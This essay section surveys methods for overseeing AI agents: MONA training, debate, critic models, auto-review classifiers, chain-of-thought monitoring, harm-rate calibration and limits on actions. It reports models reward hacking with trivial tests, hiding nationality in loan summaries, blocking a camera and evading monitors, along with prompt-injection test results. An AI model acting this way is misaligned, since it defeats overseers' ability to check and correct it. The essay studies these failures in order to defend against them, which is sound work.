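Here r(s, a) is the reward for the present action, r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards for the next two steps, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise

I(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here, I is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The formula no longer includes the rewards for later steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer judges each step to be useful when the agent takes it.

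In an invented case, the shop trains an agent to run cleanup scripts and gives it a reward of 1 if the error log is empty at the end and 0 otherwise. If the agent simply runs the script, an error occurs one time in five, so the expected reward is 0.8. If it first changes a setting so that the log no longer records errors, the reward is always 1. With ordinary training and no discounting, the agent learns to change the setting because doing so leads to a higher reward later. With MONA, the reward for changing the setting depends only on how the overseer rates that action at the time. If she sees no use for the change, the agent has no reason to learn it, even if she doesn't realise that it hides errors.

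Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point using a diagram of which variables influence which others. A MONA agent has an incentive to control the reward and approval for its current action, but not later states or rewards. It can still benefit from getting the overseer to overrate that action. The method therefore reduces multi-step reward hacking to the single-step kind, which Farquhar and colleagues argue is often easier to detect.

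### Three experiments

The researchers tested MONA in three settings they had designed so that ordinary training would lead to reward hacking. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, but ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence what the model learned about the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The code's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It received high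 rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model received lower rewards but did better on the held-back tests. Both models tried the hack during training, but only the one with ordinary training learned it. The pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

The model was too good at these problems to improve much, so the researchers had weakened it at the start by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected what the model tried during training, so an ordinary coding agent might behave differently.

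In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash acted as a monitor and penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had invented the applications so that the correct answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so a model could score very well by secretly passing on the nationality in the rewrite.

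Ordinary training taught the model to do this. The monitor gave it penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The model's summary praised her low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Each summary looks reasonable, and a reviewer who saw only one could not have known that nationality had affected its tone. Across the test applications, changing the nationality sharply reduced the score of the model with ordinary training and left the MONA model's score about the same. The MONA model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

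In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded the nationality instead of stating it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned. The experiment is good evidence that training for results can produce a hidden code, but it does not show that the monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning.

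The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and a camera would then detect it and end the task. Each block in the hole earned a reward of 1, and each step carried a penalty of 0.01. The agent could keep the task going by placing a block in front of the camera, which let it push both blocks into the hole. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, this increased the total reward as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps.

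An agent that optimised over a long enough series of steps learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent did not. The researchers also tried intermediate versions that counted the rewards for a limited number of future steps. The more steps the agent counted, the more often it found the hack. They then added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. With poor forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, they could find a number of steps that gave good results without the hack. A developer would have to know that number, which is much easier in a grid with one known hack than in a company's computer systems.

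### Approval based on outcomes

The forecast in MONA must not depend on what actually happens after the action, even though results are often the best evidence of whether an action was good. This is because an evaluator usually sees only part of the result, and an agent can change that part. The camera shows the hole only if nothing blocks it. The shop's evaluator sees an error log, which could be empty because nothing went wrong or because the agent turned off the recording. If she gives both the same reward, training favours whichever more reliably produces an empty log.

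In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes. They passed the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded it according to the resulting loan decision, instead of asking a language model to rate it. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, because the fixed decision-maker responded to tone. The agent still optimised only one step at a time, but this did not help once the approval itself carried information about the outcome.

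Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce *sycophancy*, in which a model gives people the answer they want to hear, by showing evaluators a simulation of what an AI's action leads to before they rate it. A user who sees that flattering advice leads to a bad purchase can give the advice a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues prefer ratings based on forecasts because they worry more about an agent that learns to manipulate outcomes over several steps. Both can be right about their own cases, because seeing the outcome corrects a mistaken forecast if the agent cannot influence what the evaluator sees, but rewards manipulation if it can.

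An overseer can base her approval on a pure forecast, an observed result, or something in between. A cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help her to finish the task herself, which resembles asking whether she could have thought of it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too restrictive, and that she should usually predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues. She could also hand the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But the traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without telling her why, and she would then approve the trick she wanted to prevent. Running the plan in a simulator makes approval even more like ordinary training, and waiting for the real result removes the protection altogether.

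It is still unclear how quickly the protection weakens along this range. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this by reproducing the grid experiment and extending it to approval from a learned model. A large developer would probably need learned approval, since people cannot rate every step in training. But if the approval model learns from records of which steps led to high rewards, it may reintroduce information about outcomes. An experiment on a single small grid also cannot show how the method would work for an agent that runs hundreds of commands on a live system.

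### What MONA gives up

MONA keeps an agent from learning strategies that its overseer cannot follow, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning that move, because no human overseer would have forecast its value. In Go, the reward is winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But for most of an agent's work, the reward only approximates what people want, so a strange action that earns a high reward may be brilliant or may just exploit a flaw in the reward.

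The three experiments are weak evidence of the size of this loss. In each, MONA failed to learn a strategy that the researchers had designed to be bad, so they lost nothing they valued. In the programming task, MONA even improved the real result. Measuring the loss would require tasks in which some of the strategies that overseers cannot follow are useful and others are harmful. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They recommended more monitoring instead, except where a developer could not tolerate even rare failures and did not trust the monitor to find them all.

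MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent could also persuade its overseer to overrate a single action. The overseer may ask the agent to explain an action before she rates it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. Removing the reward for multi-step hacks does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them either, since it may have learned the tendency elsewhere.

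For this reason, the size of a step matters as much in training as it does at a gate. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that a step be small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm by itself. Running all of cleanup.sql is a single step, so MONA would not protect against the damage in it. The developers would have to break the work into pieces that an overseer could understand, but they could spend much longer on each piece than a reviewer can while an agent waits. During training, an overseer can consult experts or commission research before rating a step, and the agent can then apply what it has learned without anyone repeating that work at the gate.

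A company that trains its agent on users' approvals would get little of this benefit by default. Users approve each action before its outcome, as MONA requires, but often after only a few seconds' attention. If the company also rewards the agent for finishing the whole task, the agent can learn to take early steps that make later approvals easier to get. Training each step separately would remove that incentive, but not the problem Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which tired users reward whatever is easiest to approve.

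## The view that reviewers can be given enough help to judge

A developer who cannot follow cleanup.sql might ask a colleague to look at it before she decides whether to approve it. People who want to help reviewers would have other models take the colleague's role for every action that needs approval. The developer would then not have to refuse a good action just because she could not work out its effects alone.

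### What the reviewer has to know

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a 2016 entry on a reference site, describes what alignment researchers call the informed oversight problem. An overseer rates an agent's actions, and the agent tries to get high ratings. Pursuing high ratings amounts to doing good work only if each rating is a good estimate of the action's real value to the overseer, given everything the agent knows. If the agent knows something about an action that the overseer does not, it may be able to predict that she will rate the action too high.

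A more capable overseer can still have this problem. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and the agent has to fill in a few squares that belong to one of them. It solves the whole puzzle and submits nine of its numbers. The overseer is better at Sudoku and can find solutions of her own, but most of them do not contain those nine numbers, so she cannot tell whether the numbers belong to any solution. The agent knows that they do because it worked out the full solution, which she never saw. Similarly, the shop's developer may be a better programmer than her agent but not have read the forty files it read before writing the script.

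The Sudoku agent can prove its answer by showing the full solution. A comment below the entry points out that some problems have no short proof that an answer is good, only proofs that it is bad. The entry's example is a picture that must not contain a hidden message. Most code is similar, because one working attack shows that a program is unsafe but no short argument shows that it is safe. For such problems, a reviewer needs someone to find the arguments against an action, and the agent that proposed it has little reason to look for them.

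### What a judgement costs

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks discussions of oversight pay too much attention to actions that people could never understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central difficulty is the lack of time to review each action. People could understand most actions if they investigated them for long enough, but agents take too many for that. He therefore sees the main use of scalable oversight as getting better judgements from the same amount of human time.

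In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the average action carries $50 of expected harm, so even a perfect reviewer is worth at most $50 per action on average. Suppose a database administrator can judge any script correctly in an afternoon, for $400. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $4 million and prevent $500,000 of harm. If a cheap model first picks out 200 suspicious scripts, including nine of the ten harmful ones, her reviews cost $80,000 and prevent $450,000 of harm, even though she understands scripts no better than before.

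Shlegeris distinguishes having too few reviews from waiting too long for each one. Hiring more administrators would let the shop review more scripts, but an agent might still wait all afternoon for an answer about a single script.

He allows an exception for actions so subtle that judging them would cost more than the AI project's whole budget. In those cases, it makes no difference whether people can't afford to understand the action or could never understand it. He thinks this is unlikely to matter much for early transformative models, which he expects to be not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that people couldn't understand even if the project spent its whole budget examining it.

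His argument is about the effort needed to judge actions in general, but harmful actions may take more effort to judge than the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, finding the remaining mistakes could take more effort even while the typical action stays easy to follow.

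### Help with one code change

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a 300-line change that lets customers search their past orders. One function looks up an order by its number but does not check that the order belongs to the person asking, so any customer could read another customer's address. The developer has ten minutes to decide whether to accept the change.

A critic model could read the code and report that the function lacks this check. The reviewer might need an hour to find the flaw herself, but she can confirm it in a minute. Critics help most with flaws that are hard to find but easy to verify.

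In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) says that OpenAI uses such a critic on every proposed change to its internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. The critic did much better when it could read the whole repository (all of the project's code) instead of only the changed lines. In the shop's case, another file might already check who owns each order, and a critic that could not see that file would raise a false alarm. Developers also have to choose how much the critic reports. When Trębacz asked GPT-5 for every possible issue, it found more real problems but also raised more false alarms.

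But a comment can be hard to verify. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then discovered after an hour's work that it was right. Even experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the comments found it hard to assess them in other people's code. The positive reactions are therefore evidence that developers find the critic useful, but weaker evidence that its comments are correct, and they cannot show how many flaws it misses.

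Trębacz also saw people start to rely on the critic to verify code, and warned that they might take its approval as proof that the code was safe to deploy. The critic and the agent that wrote much of the code were parts of the same model, so the critic may overlook the same flaws as the agent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives shared weights, data and training as reasons to expect such correlated errors.

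### Debate

A critic gives the developer only the case against a change. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models should argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Both would be trained to win, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. For the order search, one model might argue that the function exposes addresses. The other might reply that an earlier check prevents this, and the first might then point to a page that calls the function without the check. The developer would then have to judge one claim about one page instead of 300 lines.

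In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that, in trials with human judges and debaters, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for the problem. Suppose the case for accepting a change rests on 1,000 small claims, one of which is false. An honest opponent may have good evidence that the conclusion is wrong but no idea which claim to attack. If the judge checks a claim at random, she will find it true 999 times out of 1,000. To her, the debate looks much like one in which the argument is sound and the opponent is just stubborn.

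Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, offer a partial answer, which is a mathematical result and not an experiment. They treat human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and they set two conditions for a debate to decide a question:

- If the answer is yes, an honest debater arguing for yes persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
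- If the answer is no, an honest debater arguing for no keeps the probability that the judge accepts yes to at most s, whatever the opponent does.

Here c is greater than one half and s is less than one half. The debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs very little, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such debates exist for a wide range of problems. In their simplest case, a computation takes T steps and uses S units of memory. The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T and the judge's in proportion to S log T, while the number of questions people must answer stays constant however long the computation is.

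This is possible because an honest debater that has worked through every step can point to one where its opponent went wrong, so a person has to judge only that step. In the example of 1,000 claims, the honest debater could identify the false one because it had checked them all.

However, the result requires the models to write out reasoning that people could have checked in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may instead reach its answer by a short route that only another AI could judge, while the version that people could judge is too long for it to produce. The debaters then have to divide the problem into parts without having worked through all of them, and obfuscated arguments become possible again. Doubly-efficient debate therefore suits actions that people could understand with a lot of work, which Shlegeris regards as the usual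 kind, much better than the very subtle ones in his exception.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also intend people to judge only during training. Once the system is in use, it accepts the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw, so the shop's developer would not judge the debate herself. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which one model works without an opponent and checking takes similarly little effort.

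### Getting the agent to report what it knows

Developers could try to make the agent disclose the flaw instead of asking other models to find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. People can see the diamond only through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose prediction looks good. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond. The AI's internal model may distinguish between these plans even though the predicted pictures are identical.

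The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly when they know the answer. In the vault example, the question is whether the diamond is still there. The shop's developer would ask whether a customer can use the new search to read someone else's order.

Training a model to answer such questions is difficult because people can grade its answers only when they know the truth. In those cases, a model that answers from its own information gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The answers differ when the camera footage is misleading, but then people don't know which one to reward. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It held a competition for solutions and awarded $70,000 for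 proposals from eight people, but still considered the problem open.

### Model reviewers in use

Deployed systems mostly take a simpler approach, in which a model judges the action in the user's place. Trębacz and colleagues report that after the seven refusals in OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The user therefore faced three questions instead of 720 and might have read them more carefully, though nobody measured whether users did.

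Auto-review refused 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic requests to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data that resulted from *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the second rate fell to 90.2%, mainly, they say, because the reviewer rated the missed cases as not serious enough to refuse. More powerful models were better at detecting risk and recognising what the user wanted. However, attempts to fool Auto-review sometimes succeeded. Trębacz and colleagues say the system does not guarantee security, and they do not expect reviewers of this class ever to provide certainty. They also do not claim that it protects against a model that hides its intent.

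Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a less favourable result for Auto-review, from a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together therefore stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gap between this result and OpenAI's shows how much a catch rate depends on the cases testers choose. It does not show that OpenAI's figure is wrong, because the attacks were different, Anthropic is a competitor, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. No attacks on Claude models succeeded with Anthropic's reviewer switched on, but only 0.09% succeeded without any extra safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how well that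 reviewer judges.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes that reviewer, a model that the company calls a classifier. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action, and the classifier then reasons at length about only the ones the filter flags, much as Shlegeris's argument would suggest. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the slower stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager ones missed to 17%. At the two-stage rates, the shop would gain about $411,000 on its 10,000 requests before the cost of review, compared with $142,000 for the volunteers who saw a conventional prompt.

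These rates are uncertain, however. The test used only 52 overeager actions from real sessions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also included only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without intending it to overwrite the project's history. A better forecast of the action's effects would not correct this mistake, but the user often could immediately, because she knows what she meant. This is a reason to keep asking her about some actions even when a model is better at predicting their effects.

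Most of this evidence concerns models that replace a human reviewer. Much less is known about whether models help a person judge agents' actions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the full log gave the volunteers more facts but no analysis from a critic. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, but the testers worked without its help.

### Facts that are absent from the command

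A reviewer can understand a command and still not know enough about the situation to tell whether it is harmful. For example, "git push" is routine if it sends code to the team's private repository, but it may disclose company secrets if the repository is public, and the command may not show which it is. "git reset --hard" discards changes that nobody has saved to the project's history, so the harm depends on whether there are any.

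Anthropic therefore gave its classifier more facts. Before a push, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard work, it shows the classifier the repository's current status. Anthropic also added rules about where sensitive data may go.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, mainly by adding this context, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that context helps, although Anthropic made several changes together and does not report how much each contributed.

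The same help would work for a human reviewer. The prompt for cleanup.sql could show whether a recent backup exists and how many orders are linked to the accounts the script will delete. Looking up such facts takes much less work than running a debate, but someone has to realise beforehand that they matter. A *world model*, which predicts the state that will follow from an action, might reveal effects that nobody had thought to look up.

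More context can also make a reviewer worse. Anthropic shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Otherwise, the agent could talk the classifier into approving something, or a document with planted instructions could influence it. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. But removing it leaves the classifier with less information than the agent. If the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

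### A guarantee about the rate of harm

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that combines the scores of several weak reviewers and becomes more cautious whenever harm occurs. No reviewer has to understand everything the agent is doing.

The agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. It gives each action a a utility U(a), and each reviewer i gives it a score qᵢ(a). The penalty for an action is the total amount by which the reviewers' scores differ from their scores for the baseline a₀:

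Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system then takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ·Δ(a), where λ sets how cautious the system is. The penalty uses absolute differences, so it also discourages actions that the reviewers think are much better than the baseline.

Suppose the shop's agent assigns a utility of 0.9 to cleanup.sql and 0.2 to the baseline, which only marks accounts for later inspection. One reviewer scores the script at 0.3 and the baseline at 0.8, and another scores them at 0.6 and 0.7. The penalty for the script is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the system runs the script if λ is below about 1.17 and otherwise takes the baseline.

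After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore cancels nineteen harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near one in twenty.

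Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level at which the system always chooses the baseline. This holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of situations. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the limit in the example is 16% after 100 actions and 5.11% after 10,000.

The guarantee assumes that the baseline is always harmless, which is false if a payment service is failing and the baseline is to do nothing. At least one reviewer must also score every other action differently from the baseline. Most importantly, the system must learn whether each action caused harm. If nobody notices that a script deleted orders, the system counts the script as harmless and becomes less cautious. Late discovery also weakens the guarantee. If the harm from an action can take up to 1,000 further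 actions to be discovered, the limit after 10,000 actions rises by ten percentage points.

The method is also unsuitable for rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. In the shop's case, only ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful. Even with α set to zero, the bound would allow eleven harmful actions, so it would give the shop no guarantee.

The guarantee holds even if the reviewers judge poorly. If they cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, the system limits harm by choosing the baseline more often. Better reviewers let it do more useful work for the same amount of harm, so the amount of useful work it completes indicates whether they can judge.

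Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half of the most thorough ones contained a vulnerability that the researchers had told it to insert. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing the proposed change and four random files from the project. Always using the most thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but deployed a vulnerability in 55.0%. Always using the baseline, the least thorough solution, solved 12.0% and deployed none. With a target of 5%, the system solved 14.3% and deployed a vulnerability in 5.0%.

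The system kept close to its targets, but the reviewers seem to have contributed little. An operator who ignored them and chose at random, using the most thorough solution one time in eleven and the baseline otherwise, would also deploy vulnerabilities in 5% of cases. That operator would solve about 13.5% of the problems on average, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the system did. With a target of 25%, the system solved 19.7% of the problems at a vulnerability rate of 21.0%, while random choice at the same rate would solve about 18.5%.

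The reviewers may have been more useful in a text-based adventure game that tested ethical choices. With a target of 15%, the system reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's average reward, though rewards varied widely across ten runs.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

The Arbital entry considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, so that she has all the information the agent used, but warns that she would need to understand something about how the agent thinks. The nearest practical equivalent is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. The shop's developer might find a line saying that two accounts share a surname and are therefore probably duplicates. That would show her a mistake that she could not see in the command and that the agent's summary might omit.

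Anthropic notes that a reviewer who looks only at actions can catch a dangerous one even if the model conceals its reasoning, while a reviewer who reads the reasoning may catch bad intent behind an action that looks harmless. The chain of thought is therefore valuable for detecting concealment, the problem that reviewers of single actions are worst at catching.

But a model can act on considerations it does not write down. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reasoning that was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating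 information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including on certain sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in a code within ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes a statement in OpenAI's own system card that the company's standard evaluations also showed a decline. OpenAI calls for ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

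OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. Astra could still be better behaved, but its lower monitorability makes that harder to confirm.

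Incriminating reasoning gives a reviewer a stronger reason to refuse an action than innocent reasoning gives to approve one. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the chain of thought reveals 80% of the harmful ones, with no false alarms. An action with innocent reasoning then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. If the chain of thought reveals only 40%, the chance is about 1 in 1,700, though the reasoning looks just as innocent to the reviewer.

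## The view that limits on actions can replace foresight

A reviewer who cannot predict what an action will do may still know the most harm it could cause. A parent who gives a child $20 for the school fair doesn't know what the child will buy, but knows that the loss cannot exceed $20. On this view, a reviewer who approves an AI action should likewise certify that the harm will stay below a limit, and does not have to forecast the effects.

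Limits on actions are most useful against concealment. In the earlier example, an agent that predicted its reviewer's verdicts found scripts whose flaws she would miss, which cut her catch rate from 90% to 12%. If software stops every deletion at 100 rows, an innocent-looking script doesn't help the agent, because the software only counts rows.

### Approving a script and approving a bounded call

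Suppose the shop's agent can deal with the duplicate accounts in two ways. It can run cleanup.sql on the live database, or it can call a tool that changes at most 100 rows of a copied customers table and lets anyone on the team undo the change for a week. To approve the script for what it will do, the developer must know:

- what every command in it does, including any code it downloads or assembles while running
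- which further deletions the database will carry out automatically
- what the tables contain at that moment, and who else is using them
- which other programs rely on the records
- whether the script can send data anywhere
- what the agent will do with the output.

To approve the call, she must know:

- that software the agent cannot alter stops it at 100 rows
- that the table really is a copy, and no live program reads it
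- that the tool can do nothing else, such as email the rows to someone
- that the saved version is complete and the team has permission to restore it
- that somebody will look at the result within the week
- how many of these calls the agent can make.

She does not need to know which rows the agent will change, or why. The list for the call is as long as the list for the script, but an engineer can check most of the call's list once and rely on it for thousands of calls, while the developer has to go through the script's list again every time the agent writes a new script.

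Changing a copy leaves the duplicates in the live shop. Somebody still has to move the changes into the live table, and the limit does not cover that step. But by then the developer can look at up to 100 actual changes instead of predicting them.

A limit also reduces the value of reviewing each action. Suppose a wrong row costs at most $40 to fix, even if nobody notices it within the week, so one call can do at most $4,000 of damage. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the ten harmful ones would then cost at most $40,000 instead of $500,000. A reviewer with the volunteers' rates for a conventional prompt would prevent at most $18,000 of that damage, while refusing harmless actions would cost the shop about $83,000. The shop would do better to let every call run and have the reviewer check the limit instead.

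### Why reading the code is not enough

Software that reads scripts in advance and rejects any that would delete an order cannot judge every possible script correctly. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. The theorem shows that for any *non-trivial* property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has it.

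Suppose a checker could always determine whether a script would delete an order. For any calculation that touches no orders, we could write a script that runs the calculation to the end and then deletes an order. The script would delete an order exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer would also show whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

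Some code can still be checked despite the theorem. A one-line script that prints the date clearly deletes nothing, and software can prove that much more complicated programs are safe. A checker can also be reliable if it approves only the scripts it can prove harmless and rejects the rest, though it will then reject more harmless scripts. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check them all.

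Another option is to restrict the language in which the agent makes requests. If a request can contain only a table's name, a simple condition and a maximum number of rows, with no loops or calls to other programs, a checker can always determine the most it could change. But the restriction has to be complete. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, could do harm through the functions it calls.

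The theorem is also about prediction, so software can still enforce a limit while a program runs. A database can stop a script at the 101st deletion without anyone having predicted that the script would get that far. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that does something similar for whole tasks. The system applies an agent's file changes to a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages in a queue, and checks everything together before making the changes permanent or sending the messages. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it had permission to work. The system counted the deletions on the copy, found more than its policy allowed, and discarded them all.

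Neither method can tell whether the agent deleted the right records. A script that removes 90 genuine customers stays within a limit of 100.

### Restrictions that exclude almost nothing

Some rules that appear to restrict an AI's actions permit nearly all of them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule allowing an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. Some of OpenAI's staff had similar rules allowing "python" commands.

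Another 5% of users allowed any command. Only 49.5% had written a rule allowing shell commands, so nearly everyone who had written one had allowed almost every command. Anthropic's auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip its model reviewer, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A rule that approves future actions automatically can lead to real damage. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, who clicked "allow always" when a package installation got stuck, then watched the agent run a deletion command over their home folders.

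A tool's name can also be misleading. An AI system that helped Waghmare and Sufi rate tools suggested that a browser's "find" function had no effects, because it overlooked an option to write the output to a file. A better test of a restriction is to ask what an attacker could do without breaking it. If an attacker could delete the database, the restriction does not bound the harm, even if the agent has never tried to.

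### Undo in place of prior judgement

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people can often judge a result more easily than a proposal. For example, tasting a cake is probably a better way to judge it than checking the recipe. They accept that checking the process might be better for some things, such as an audit report. But in many cases, they would let an agent act first and have a person check the result, as long as the person can undo the action or the system limits the damage.

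The system built by Patil and colleagues offers two ways to undo a change to a database. It can keep the change provisional until the user accepts it or rolls it back. Rolling back is guaranteed to restore the earlier state, but other users may have to wait while the change is pending. Or the system can make the change immediately and ask a language model to write a command that reverses it. The model also writes a miniature database for testing this command, so the same misunderstanding could make both the command and its test wrong. The researchers do not report how often either method succeeds.

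In a small experiment in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), restoring the saved version of an agent's instructions brought back its earlier behaviour. Undos written by a model that couldn't see the old version did not, but the researchers tried only three, all worded much alike.

The reviewer could also ask how an action would be undone before she approves it. The system in *POLAR* (2026) works out recovery steps in advance for her to inspect. She then has to judge whether those steps would restore the database, which may be easier than foreseeing everything the action could do to it.

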